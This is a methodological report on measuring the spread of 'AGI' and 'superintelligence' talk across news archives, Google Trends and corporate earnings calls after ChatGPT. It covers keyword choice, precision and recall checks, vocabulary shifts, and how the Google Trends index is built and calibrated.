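# Measuring the spread of AGI talk in news, search and corporate earnings calls after ChatGPT

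## What attention measures record

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual or economically valuable tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Few people outside AI research and philosophy used either term until after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes AGI as a once-fringe idea that has become a rallying cry for the leading AI laboratories, with a place in their research plans, their marketing and debates over policy.

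An attention measure is a count or index of how much people search for, write about or mention a subject. Those used to track the spread of AGI talk include how often Google users search for "AGI", how many newspaper articles contain the term, and how many chief executives say it to investors.

An arrival forecast gives a date for AGI or a similar milestone, or a probability that the milestone comes by a given date. Such a forecast can exist long before any search index could record interest in it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) made the case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, or by about 2033. It came out the year Google was founded.

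Inferring a change in forecasts from a rise in attention requires its own evidence, and so does treating talk about AI in general as talk about AGI. Commentators often do both, and either may be right in a given case.

### Two words with several meanings

Counts of the word "AGI" combine uses with different meanings. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult and deliberately leaves out economic value. It scores systems on ten equally weighted components of human cognition, following a theory that underlies many human intelligence tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories. A model with that zero could score at most 90%, so it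 would fall short of this definition even if it met the Charter's. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a lower bar of median human performance on most cognitive tasks.

The meaning of "superintelligence" has drifted further. Bostrom meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Genewein and colleagues require a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and they exclude systems that excel in only one domain, such as the Go program AlphaGo. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) begins with the conventional contrast, in which AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it, but it also announces a Microsoft team with "Superintelligence" in its name and promises a "medical superintelligence",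 a system for one domain. Since 2025 politicians have also used the word as a loose label for AI in general. A newspaper article about the Microsoft team adds to the count of "superintelligence" even if it doesn't discuss machines that are smarter than humans.

### Why attention and belief can part

Searches for AGI can rise without anyone's expectations changing. Suppose a woman hears on the radio that AGI is two years away. She thinks this is nonsense, but searches "what is AGI" to find out what the term means. Her brother, who has expected AGI by 2030 for years, hears the same programme and doesn't search because he already knows the term. Google records one more search, from the sibling who doubts the forecast, though neither has changed their mind.

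Researchers studying politics have compared people's opinions with their searches. *How affect shapes online information seeking about political actors* (Puschmann, Rauxloh and colleagues, 2025) combined surveys of 1,863 Germans with 20 months of tracking data from their browsers and phones. Compared with people who had neutral feelings about a politician, those who strongly liked the politician had 48.5% higher odds of searching for them, and those who strongly disliked the politician had 54.4% higher odds. The difference between the two figures is well within chance, so strong feeling was associated with searching about as much whether it was positive or negative. The wording of the queries often didn't show which feeling the searcher had either, since just under a quarter contained only the politician's name, just as a search for AGI may contain only that term.

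Jungherr, Schoen and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Digital Trace Data in the Study of Public Opinion* that Twitter mentions track attention to politics, which sometimes goes along with support but often does not. They compared Twitter messages from the twelve weeks before Germany's 2013 election with polls and with the result. The Pirate Party, small but popular among heavy internet users, had 29% of all hashtag mentions of parties and 2.2% of the vote. German users could also add a plus or minus sign to a party's hashtag to show approval or disapproval. The right-wing party AfD received 24,845 approving messages and 24,929 disapproving ones, which a plain count would add together. The polls moved little over those weeks, while mentions jumped with television debates and controversies.

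Attention can still have effects of its own. *In Search of Attention* (Da, Engelberg and Gao, 2010) found that a rise in Google searches for a stock predicted a higher price over the next two weeks and a reversal within the year. The reversal suggests that the searches did not reflect lasting news about what the companies were worth.

This evidence comes from elections and share prices, so it doesn't prove that attention to AGI is unrelated to beliefs about its arrival. The link may be tighter for AGI, but anyone who wants to infer a forecast from search data would need to show that.

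### Who leaves the traces

Most people who search want information, such as a definition, the story behind a headline, or material for an essay. Da and colleagues proposed searches as a direct measure of attention because people who search for something are paying attention to it, whereas a newspaper can print an article that nobody reads. But we can't tell from a query why someone searched, and sometimes not even what they meant ("AGI" is also adjusted gross income, a line on American tax forms). This can cause large errors. *Measuring Investor Attention Using Google Search* analyzed 2.7 billion website visits that followed searches for the stock tickers of large American companies, and found that 69% of the searches had nothing to do with investing.

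Newspaper articles record the choices of editors, who react to events, rival papers and what they think readers will open. An article about AGI is evidence that an editor found the subject worth covering, but it is weak evidence of what readers think about AGI and even weaker evidence of what the editor thinks. When forty local papers reprint one agency story, a news archive may hold forty articles that result from a single decision.

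On quarterly earnings calls, managers of listed companies present results and answer analysts' questions, and they have good reason to use words that make the business sound well placed to investors. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) observe in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, a study of how people make sense of AI, that entrepreneurs and journalists use the term "AI" to command attention for their work. An analyst may also be the one who brings the word up, in which case the transcript records the analyst's interest and the manager's polite reply.

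A listed American company has to describe the main risks to its business in its annual report, and having warned of a danger helps its defense if shareholders later sue. Its lawyers may therefore include a technology that nobody in the company expects to see soon. They also tend to keep a paragraph once it is in, so the number of filings that mention the technology can stay high after interest has faded.

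Because of these differences, the share of news articles containing "AGI" cannot be meaningfully compared with the share of annual reports containing it. Even if both were 5%, the two figures would be almost unrelated.

### Mentions, documents and denominators

A mention count is the number of times a term occurs in a set of texts. Document share is the percentage of texts that contain the term at least once. An invented example with 100 earnings calls in each of two quarters shows how differently the two measures can change. In this example, every call that mentions AGI also mentions AI.

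| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Calls in the set | 100 | 100 |
| Calls that mention AI | 20 | 50 |
| Calls that mention AGI | 10 | 10 |
| Mentions of AGI | 10 | 30 |
| AGI calls as a share of all calls | 10% | 10% |
| AGI calls as a share of AI calls | 50% | 20% |

Mentions of AGI have tripled. The document share has not changed, because the same number of calls contain the word; perhaps nine managers each said it once and a tenth manager said it 21 times. Among calls that mention AI, the share that also mention AGI has fallen by more than half, because many more companies now talk about AI. A journalist could use this table to write "AGI talk triples", "AGI talk flat" or "AGI loses ground" without misstating a number. The mention count measures intensity, and a few enthusiasts can raise it. Document share is the better measure of spread, which is usually what people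 want to know.

The last two rows differ only in the denominator, the total by which the counter divides. The choice of denominator also changes the result in real data. Jungherr and colleagues count a message once for each party it names, however many of that party's hashtags it contains, so their "mentions" are closer to a document count than to a mention count in the sense used here. Because one message can name several parties, the Pirate Party's 114,710 messages are 29% of all party mentions but 38% of the messages that named any party. The overlap is larger among users, where the percentages who named each of the eight parties in a hashtag add up to about 248%.

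Raw totals are worse, because archives grow. If a data vendor adds another hundred companies to its collection, the number of calls that mention AGI may double even if managers talk about it no more often than before. Even the share of documents that mention a term counts a passing remark the same as a full discussion. Anthis and colleagues collected newspaper articles that contained at least one AI-related term, then kept only the text within two sentences of such a term. The articles averaged 789 words, of which an average of 84 remained.

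OpenAI's own documents are a good test of these measures. The OpenAI Charter uses the abbreviation "AGI" 12 times. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the chief executive's restatement of what guides the company, is more than twice as long and uses it twice. Document share would show no change, because both texts contain the word. Both also give OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), which dates the Charter to 2018, describes the new text as more political and more concerned with the present. That seems fair, and it is a change of emphasis. Anyone who saw only the fall from 12 to 2 might have reported that OpenAI had given up on AGI, but a few months later its president said that the company had reached it.

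### Dates for reading the curves

Attention measures jump when something happens, so a reader needs the main events to hand.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4, a much stronger model |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter that asks laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months |
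| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement that calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war |
| 30 June 2025 | Meta, the owner of Facebook, sets up Meta Superintelligence Labs |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI begins to release GPT-6 Astra |

Some of these events are hard to tell apart. GPT-4 and the pause letter came eight days apart in March 2023, so monthly counts can't separate their effects. Meta announced its laboratory on the last day of a quarter, so quarterly data put the announcement in one quarter and nearly all the reaction in the next. Earnings calls also lag events. ChatGPT was released after most companies had finished their autumn calls, so its first full effect on calls could only come in early 2023.

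The words used in coverage also vary by event. The extinction statement of May 2023 contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence", and reporters could cover it at length without using either. But any article that gives the full name of Meta's laboratory contains "superintelligence".

Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, an article that mentions AGI may be about whether it already exists. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes the company has reached AGI, though he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the company said that the model meaningfully approximates AGI. A count of mentions gives articles that reject Brockman's view the same weight as articles that share it. Forecasts have a related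 problem, because people who agree with Brockman have no future date to give. OpenAI released the model first to selected organisations and then to paying customers, so searches may show two increases where the table has one date.

### The order of work

The researcher chooses which words to count before looking at any curve, then counts them in searches, news articles, and company calls and filings. The researcher also reads a sample of the texts to find out what the mentions mean, because a total includes predictions, jokes and product names alike. Forecasts of AGI's arrival have to be collected separately, from people who have stated a date or a probability. It makes sense to compare the counts with the forecasts only after these steps. Jungherr and colleagues report that most studies linking Twitter to election results or polls worked in the reverse order, looking for a match when both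 were already known, which tends to produce one.

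## Choosing the words to count

A search of a news archive for "AGI" returns every article that contains the abbreviation, whatever it stands for. The count can include articles about other subjects and miss articles that discuss artificial general intelligence in other words. Both errors vary in size over time, so a poorly chosen search term can produce a rise or fall that never happened.

### Other things called AGI

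On American tax forms, AGI means adjusted gross income, which is a person's total income minus certain deductions and helps determine who qualifies for many tax credits. The Internal Revenue Service also asks people who file electronically to confirm their identity with the previous year's figure, so some of them look up on Google how to find it. Returns are normally due in mid-April, so searches and advice columns about this AGI are concentrated in the first months of the year. GPT-4 and the pause letter both came out during the 2023 tax season, and a careless researcher could mistake searches by people doing their taxes for a response to those events.

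In company documents, "AGI" can also refer to a company. Ag Growth International, a Canadian maker of grain storage and handling equipment, calls itself AGI, and its managers use the name on their earnings calls. It could easily have the most mentions in a quarter when ten other companies each bring up artificial general intelligence once. Alamos Gold, a Canadian mining company, trades in Toronto and New York under the ticker AGI, which appears in its press releases and in market reports. Researchers can remove both companies by name from a set of earnings calls. In a news archive, they can exclude articles that contain "adjusted gross income" or "Alamos Gold", though this also removes the occasional article that discusses artificial general intelligence as well.

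Search settings also affect the count. A search that matches parts of words finds "agi" inside "managing" and "packaging", which are common on earnings calls, and inside "imagine" and "MAGI", the tax term for modified adjusted gross income. A search that ignores capitalization also finds AgI, the chemical formula for silver iodide, which appears in articles about cloud seeding. Matching only the whole word "AGI" in capitals removes these false matches. Most software treats a hyphen as the end of a word, though, so the stricter search still finds ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for testing AI systems.

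### The move away from "AGI" in 2025

A change of vocabulary can make a count too low, just as false hits make it too high. Vocabulary changed in 2025, when several of the executives who had done most to spread the term "AGI" stopped wanting to use it. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, compares their earlier and later statements. In January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI; by the summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". In April, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted AGI within three to five years; by August he was urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng and David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, both called AGI overhyped.

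Some AI leaders never liked the term "AGI". The Verge's *AI companies are sick of their favorite buzzword* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as having "always thought of it as a marketing term", and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying he tends to steer away from conversations about AGI. Amodei prefers "powerful AI".

The change began before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, although Goldman attributes much of it to that model, which disappointed many people. In July, Siegler's *The Endless Rebranding of AI* had already described a drift from "AGI" to "superintelligence", which he traces partly to Microsoft's contract with OpenAI. The contract limited Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, which made the word awkward for both companies, and Altman began to talk more about superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had by then named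 his new company Safe Superintelligence. Meta followed with its Superintelligence Labs and a promise of "personal superintelligence", and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman followed with "humanist superintelligence".

Siegler also noticed that Altman had recently gone back to saying "AGI" quite often. Usage went back and forth, so researchers can't account for it by switching keywords on a chosen date.

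The number of articles containing "AGI" can fall even when coverage of human-level AI stays the same. Suppose newspapers print 1,000 articles on the subject in each of two years. In the first year 800 contain "AGI", but in the second only 500 do, because executives and reporters have turned to "superintelligence". The count for "AGI" falls by more than a third, and the count for "superintelligence" probably rises sharply. Counting articles that contain either word avoids most of this error. This treats the words as synonyms, which Bostrom would not accept, but many writers do the same. Siegler quotes a *Wall Street Journal* article that refers to "AI superintelligence, or AGI". A researcher who needs to distinguish human-level from superhuman AI will have to read the articles.

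Adding "powerful AI" to the list is less attractive because, although Amodei uses it for something close to AGI, a company may also describe its scheduling software as a powerful AI tool. Counting words in public texts may also miss some talk of AGI. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that it was smarter for AI companies to discuss AGI in private with their investors. If he is right, a fall in public mentions would partly reflect executives moving the discussion to private settings.

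Articles about the retreat from a word also contain the word. Goldman's report that AGI talk is out uses "AGI" more than 40 times.

### How "super intelligence" came to mean AI in general

The American government caused a much larger disturbance over ten days in 2026. On 19 September President Donald Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose a new name for artificial intelligence. The options were Superior Intelligence, Extreme Intelligence and Supreme Intelligence, but not "super intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump Polls Public on Renaming Artificial Intelligence*). Three days later, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all United States documents would from then on use "super" in place of "artificial" (Jira, 2026, *Trump says he's renaming AI to 'super intelligence'*). In another Truth Social vote, super intelligence beat superior intelligence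 with 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). On 29 September Trump signed the executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026).

The order covers the executive branch's letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Dickey's *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's reading of the order, points out that the order leaves statutes alone and does not require agencies to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or other historical documents. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress. Until Congress acts, "super intelligence" covers whatever federal law already counts as artificial intelligence, which is machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet goals that people set. That includes a film recommendation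 service. In federal documents written since the order, the phrase therefore no longer implies machines smarter than people.

Spelling helps a little in telling the two senses apart. The technology industry usually writes "superintelligence" as one word and Trump writes "Super Intelligence" as two, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. But Giella's article mostly uses the single word, even for Trump's version, and before September 2026 plenty of people typed two words when they meant Bostrom's idea. A word list needs the one-word, two-word and hyphenated spellings, and a person still has to sort the results. The official abbreviation, "SI", does not work as a keyword because it also refers to the international system of units, *Sports Illustrated* and, if the search ignores capitals, silicon, and any of these uses could far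 outnumber the political one.

A researcher also can't assume that every federal text switched on 29 September. Giella found that the State Department described an initiative as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, then used "AI" four times later on the same page. In an Energy Department announcement of awards for super intelligence in science, half of the 12 listed projects had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". From the autumn of 2026, a count of either phrase alone in government documents will therefore be inaccurate, by an amount that varies between agencies.

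Some older material has changed as well. In June 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) referred to the "AI Action Plan" that Trump had released in July 2025. By 1 December, *Lead the World in SI*, a White House web page listing the administration's achievements, called the same document "America's SI Action Plan". The menu on *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the fact sheet that accompanied the order, still listed a page called "Lead the World in AI". Anyone who collects government pages today and dates them by the events they describe will date the new vocabulary to more than a year before it existed. Copies saved at the time, such as those in the Internet Archive, avoid this problem.

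Companies may also have to use the term "super intelligence". In late November Trump, complaining about a Fox News presenter, wrote that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would soon make it mandatory. EconoTimes' *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Push Trails 'Artificial Intelligence' Searches* (2026) notes that the order binds only federal agencies and that the SEC doesn't regulate news broadcasts. But the SEC does regulate what listed companies disclose. If it ever adopted such a rule, thousands of annual reports could start using the term within a year, even if none of the companies had changed its view of AI.

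### What the search figures compare

Two reports on Google searches for the new phrase seem to contradict each other. Cawley's *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (2026), published on the technology site TechRadar on 13 October, reported a threefold rise in American searches. On 29 November CNN's chief data analyst, Harry Enten, said that "basically nobody" was picking up the name. According to *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* (Charles, 2026), his evidence was that people in all 50 states had searched for "artificial intelligence" more than for "super intelligence" over the previous month.

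Both findings can be true, because TechRadar's figure compares a phrase with its own past, while Enten's compares two phrases over the same month. If "super intelligence" rose from 2 searches in every 100,000 to 6 while "artificial intelligence" stood at 50, it would have tripled and still be searched less in every state. The periods also differ. Enten's month began more than two weeks after the TechRadar article, by which time the initial curiosity may have passed.

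Neither figure measures how many people have adopted the name. The headline gives a threefold rise without the starting point, and searches for a phrase that few people looked up in August could triple because of one speech at the United Nations. The state tally records only which phrase led in each state, so a 1% margin everywhere would have produced the same 50–0 result as a 99% margin. Enten also compared the spelled-out phrases, although many people who want to read about artificial intelligence surely type "AI".

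From late September 2026, American Google searches for "super intelligence" are close to useless as a measure of interest in machines that surpass people. Someone who types the phrase may only want to know what Trump has renamed, or may be looking for a website. Arcand (2026) reports in *Trump Leans Into 'Super Intelligence' As Administration Launches New Search Engine* that the administration gave the same name to an AI search engine for federal services.

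### Uses that a keyword mixes together

Even when "AGI" means artificial general intelligence, the person using it may be making almost any point about it. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'*, reports that Huang was responding to an unusual test Fridman had proposed, whether AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Fridman had asked if that might happen within five to 20 years. Huang thought it was possible already, adding that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable. He later put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

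Kahn writes that few AI researchers accept Fridman's test and concludes that the best models fall short of human abilities. So one news story can contain both Huang's claim and the reporter's rejection of it.

The main uses look like this:

| Use | Example | Date to record as a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Schmidt in April 2025: AGI within three to five years | 2028–2030 |
| Claim that AGI exists | Huang in March 2026 | None, since he thinks it has arrived |
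| Denial | The AI researcher Ben Goertzel in August 2025: GPT-5 is nowhere near true AGI | None |
| Name | Meta Superintelligence Labs, ARC-AGI | None |

Goertzel's statement is only about GPT-5. Someone who thinks that model fell far short of AGI may still expect AGI within a few years, so a researcher who counts every denial as scepticism will misread such people.

Not every name belongs to a laboratory or a product. OpenAI's head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas", as Goldman reports.

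Much coverage fits none of the four rows. Reporters have written at length about whether the term AGI means anything, and about the AGI clause in the contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, which tied part of the definition to about $100 billion in profits. These articles are relevant to a count of AGI talk but don't help measure beliefs about AGI's arrival, so they need their own category.

### Checking a word list by hand

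A researcher can measure how well a word list works by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the texts a keyword finds that are about the subject. Recall is the share of all texts about the subject that the keyword finds. A search for "artificial general intelligence" should have high precision, because hardly anyone uses the full phrase for anything else, but its recall will be low wherever people only say "AGI".

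Suppose that a search for "AGI" in a year of newspaper articles produces 1,000 hits.

1. Write down what counts as relevant before reading anything. The rule has to settle cases such as ARC-AGI, and articles that mention AGI once in passing.
2. Draw 200 of the 1,000 articles at random. The 200 most recent, or the 200 that the archive ranks highest, won't do, because they may differ from the rest.
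3. Have two people code each article separately, then compare.
4. Divide the number of relevant articles by 200.

If the coders agree that 130 of the 200 sampled articles are relevant, precision is 65%, and the best estimate is that 650 of the 1,000 hits are relevant. A different sample could have given a different figure, so the estimate needs an interval. The standard error of a proportion p in a sample of n is √(p(1−p)/n), here √(0.65 × 0.35/200), or about 3.4 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of about 58–72%, or roughly 580 to 720 relevant articles. Because the sample is a fifth of all the hits, a correction narrows the interval slightly, to 59–71%. Coding four times as many articles would halve the standard error before that correction, but that is a lot of reading for a modest gain.

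The two coders will disagree about some articles, and the percentage they agree on overstates how reliable their labels are. If each marks 65% of the articles as relevant, they would agree on 54.5% of them even if they assigned the labels at random (0.65² + 0.35²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, counts only agreement beyond that level. If the coders agree on 180 of the 200 articles, or 90%, their kappa is (0.90 − 0.545)/(1 − 0.545), or 0.78, which is respectable. A much lower value usually means that the rule for relevance is vague, and the coders should rewrite it and start again with fresh articles.

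Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on articles that the search did not find. The usual approach is to search again with a broader list, which might add "superintelligence" in its various spellings, "human-level AI", "general intelligence" and "powerful AI". Suppose this finds 4,000 more articles, and the researcher codes a random 300 of them and finds 30 relevant, or 10%. This implies that "AGI" missed about 400 relevant articles. The two lists together found about 650 + 400 = 1,050 relevant articles, so the recall of "AGI" alone is 650/1,050, or 62%. Allowing for chance in both samples, the 95% interval is about 54% to 70%. True recall is probably lower than 62%, since the broad list will have missed some relevant articles too.

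In this example, the original search returned 1,000 hits, close to the estimated true total of 1,050, but only because 350 irrelevant articles offset most of the 400 relevant ones it missed. These errors won't keep offsetting each other in tax season, when more articles use "AGI" to mean adjusted gross income, or when executives switch to other terms.

For this reason one check at the start isn't enough. The corrected total for any period is

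relevant texts = hits × precision ÷ recall

and both ratios have to come from that period. A researcher who applies the precision of October to the hits of April will count tax advice as AGI talk. For a series that runs from 2022 to 2026, I would not trust a single pooled sample; at a minimum there should be separate samples for the tax months, for the second half of 2025, and for the weeks since 19 September 2026.

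The same coded sample can also separate the uses. If 40 of the 200 articles contain a forecast, then about 200 of the 1,000 hits do, with an interval of roughly 145 to 255. That estimate is more useful for studying beliefs than the total of 1,000, though it still combines forecasts of AGI in 2027 with forecasts of AGI in 2060.

### Narrow list, broad list or language model

A narrow list, perhaps just "artificial general intelligence" and a capitalized "AGI" with the known false hits removed, takes little work to use, and anyone can repeat the count. It suits a short period when vocabulary is stable. Over the whole period since ChatGPT, the share of AGI talk it catches changes, and this will look like a change in attention.

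A broad list keeps up better with changes in wording but brings in far more irrelevant material, which made up nine out of ten of the additional articles in the example above. Without a hand check, a broad list is worse than a narrow one, because its total will mostly reflect whatever companies are calling "powerful AI" that month.

The third option is to collect texts with the broad list and have a language model apply the coding rules to each. The model can sort 5,000 articles into forecasts, claims, denials and names much faster than two people could, and it can use context to distinguish a grain-bin manufacturer from an AI laboratory. It can't recover texts the broad list missed. Its instructions may also need to explain recent changes in meaning, since a model trained before September 2026 would have no basis for reading "Super Intelligence" in a federal press release as ordinary AI.

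The hand-coded articles can test the model, provided that nobody used them to write its instructions. The researcher should weight the results, because each article in the sample of 200 stands for five hits, while each in the sample of 300 stands for about 13. If the model identifies 124 of the 130 relevant articles in the smaller sample and 21 of the 30 in the larger, its unweighted success rate is 145 of 160, or 91%, but its weighted rate is about 900 of 1,050, or 86%. The researcher should also use one version of the model for the whole series, because a new version may classify articles differently and create a jump in the count when it is introduced.

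The broad list with a language model and a hand check is the best choice for newspapers over several years. Earnings calls may contain so few hits for "AGI" that a person can read them all, which is better than using any classifier. Neither method works for Google searches, because Google does not release individual queries. Researchers can instead use a narrow phrase or one of Google's "topics", which OECD.AI's note *Google Trends Data* describes as predefined headings that combine alternative spellings, other languages and related words. With a topic, researchers don't have to guess at spellings, but Google decides what the topic includes.

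Anyone who adds a word to the list partway through should recount the whole series. Since September 2026, it has also made sense to report the two-word "super intelligence" separately, so readers can see how much of a rise comes from the White House.

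## Reading search interest from Google Trends

Google Trends is a free website that charts search interest in a query since 2004. Search interest is the query's share of all Google searches, scaled from 0 to 100, where 100 is the query's own peak. Google doesn't publish the number of searches, and researchers can't read individual searches to see what they were about, as they can with newspaper articles. Anyone can make a chart in seconds, so these charts are often the first evidence people cite for a rise in attention, but they are easy to misread.

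### How Google makes the index

Google works from a random sample, because, as Google explains in its help pages, the full set of billions of searches a day would take too long to process. It drops repeated searches by the same person within a short time. For each week or month, it divides the searches for a query by all searches in the same place and period. The highest share in the chart becomes 100, and Google expresses every other share as a percentage of that peak, rounded to a whole number:

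index in period t = round(100 × sₜ ÷ s_max), where sₜ = kₜ ÷ nₜ

Here kₜ is the number of searches for the query in the sample for period t, nₜ is the number of all searches in that sample, and s_max is the largest share that any query in the chart reaches in any period. An invented example leaves the sampling aside:

| | Searches for "AGI" | All searches | Share | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 per million | 50 |
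| Second month | 2,000 | 2 billion | 1 per million | 50 |
| Third month | 2,000 | 1 billion | 2 per million | 100 |

Google Trends measures a term's share of all searches. If searches for "AGI" and total searches both double in a month, the index stays flat. If total searches then fall by half while searches for "AGI" hold steady, the index doubles. The highest share in each chart is set to 100, however many searches it represents, so an obscure query charted on its own reaches 100 just as "YouTube" does.

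### Noise, zeros and a moving peak

Two people who download the same chart on different days will get slightly different numbers. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) explain in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* that Google stores each result for up to a day and draws a new sample after midnight UTC. The differences matter most for rare queries. If a week's sample contains 100 searches for a rare phrase, the standard error is about 10% of the value (√100 ÷ 100), and with 25 searches it is about 20%. An unusually high draw in the peak week lowers every other value in the chart, because Google divides by the peak. Google also adds random noise to protect privacy, and warns that an apparent spike in a rare query may not reflect any real searches.

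Google Trends can show a 0 even when people searched for a term. This happens when searches fall below a privacy threshold that Google doesn't disclose, or when the term shares a chart with one more than 200 times as popular and its value rounds down to 0. Zeros caused by the privacy threshold have become more common. Djorno and colleagues, who tracked hundreds of flu-related queries in every American state, found that the number of zeros in their data rose by 40% at the start of 2024 and stayed high, perhaps because Google had changed its algorithm. For the same reason, searches for a little-used AI term could appear to drop that winter even if they didn't.

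Setting the peak to 100 also makes charts saved at different times hard to compare. In a training exercise for journalists, Google News Initiative's *Basics of Google Trends*, readers lengthen the period of a chart and watch the 100 move to another date. Suppose search interest in "AGI" hits a record in spring 2023 and someone saves the chart that summer, with the record at 100. If interest in 2025 reaches four times that level, a new chart covering both years will show the same week of 2023 at 25. A reader who joins the two charts end to end will get the history badly wrong.

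In July 2025, Google (2025) announced a test version of an API that lets programs request Trends data directly and keeps the same scale from one request to the next. Google still describes it as a limited test for selected developers. The API covers the past 1,800 days, so on 5 December 2026 its data start at 31 December 2021. That start date moves forward daily, and by early November 2027 the API will hold nothing from before ChatGPT. Saving the data now would preserve the longest baseline for anyone with access who needs one.

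### The break in January 2022

Google also changed how it collects the data shortly before the period this report covers. Myburgh (2022), in *Infodemiologists Beware*, caught the change partly by luck. In June 2022 he had downloaded weekly figures for 421 topics in 30 countries from Google Health Trends, a related service for researchers. On 18 July Google switched to a more comprehensive sample and recalculated all figures from 1 January 2022 onwards. Myburgh downloaded the same series again four days later.

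The old and new versions of a series had a median correlation of about 0.96 for each year from 2019 to 2021. For 2022 the median was 0.26, and the new values were mostly higher. The 2022 figure is rough because the comparison covers only about 20 weeks and Myburgh had only one download from before the switch. But unusually large differences became more common in all 30 countries.

Myburgh's data did not come from the public site, but Djorno and colleagues report that the site has its own notice of a change to data collection in 2022, following others in 2011 and 2016. They treat figures from before and after January 2022 as not directly comparable. A chart that runs from 2019 to 2023 may therefore show AI terms rising eleven months before ChatGPT even if interest had not changed. The safest baseline is January to November 2022, which is short but falls entirely after the change.

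### Search terms and topics

Google Trends users can enter "AGI" as a search term or a topic. A search term matches the words themselves, in any order and with other words before or after them, so "AGI" also picks up tax-season searches such as "where do I find my AGI". Quotation marks keep a phrase together, a plus sign adds alternatives, and a minus sign removes searches that contain a given word.

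Unlike the search term "Munich", the Google Trends topic for Munich also includes searches for "München" and "Monaco di Baviera". Google recommends using a topic where one exists. A topic for artificial general intelligence should leave out most searches for "AGI" in the tax sense, adjusted gross income, and include searches in Spanish or Japanese.

The topic depends on Google's guesses about what people meant by "AGI", and nobody outside the company can check them. OECD analysts had to remove Adobe Illustrator from the topics that Google listed as related to artificial intelligence (*Google Trends Data*). Google may also revise its groupings without notice. It therefore makes sense to chart both the topic and the quoted phrase "artificial general intelligence". If only the topic jumps, most likely either Google has reclassified some searches or people have switched to the abbreviation.

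### Putting rare and popular queries on one scale

A direct comparison of "AGI" with "ChatGPT" wastes most of the information. If "ChatGPT" is 100 times as popular, the best week for "AGI" will read 1 and most of the others will read 0. West (2020), in *Calibration of Google Trends Time Series*, solves this by connecting the two through queries of middling popularity. West, a computer scientist at the Swiss university EPFL, calls the set of connecting queries an anchor bank. The method works like this, for one country and one period at a time:

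1. Choose anchor queries that range from very popular to obscure. West used 100 foods and dishes, and added six names of well-known websites because no food is popular enough for the top of the scale.
2. Sort them by a rough guess at their popularity and request charts of overlapping groups: the first to the fifth, the second to the sixth, and so on. (Five was the limit for one chart; Google now gives it as eight.)
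3. Within each chart, divide the peak of one query by the peak of another. Discard any pair in which either peak is below 10, because rounding distorts small numbers most.
4. Multiply these ratios along a chain until every anchor has a value relative to a single reference query. West's was "facebook". If several chains connect an anchor to the reference, use the one with the smallest rounding error.
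5. Chart the new query with an anchor from the middle of the list. If the new query is less than a tenth as popular, try the less popular half of the list; if it is more than ten times as popular, try the other half. Repeat until the two are within a factor of ten.
6. Multiply the ratio from that last chart by the anchor's value. This gives the new query's peak on the reference scale, and the rest of its series scales in proportion.

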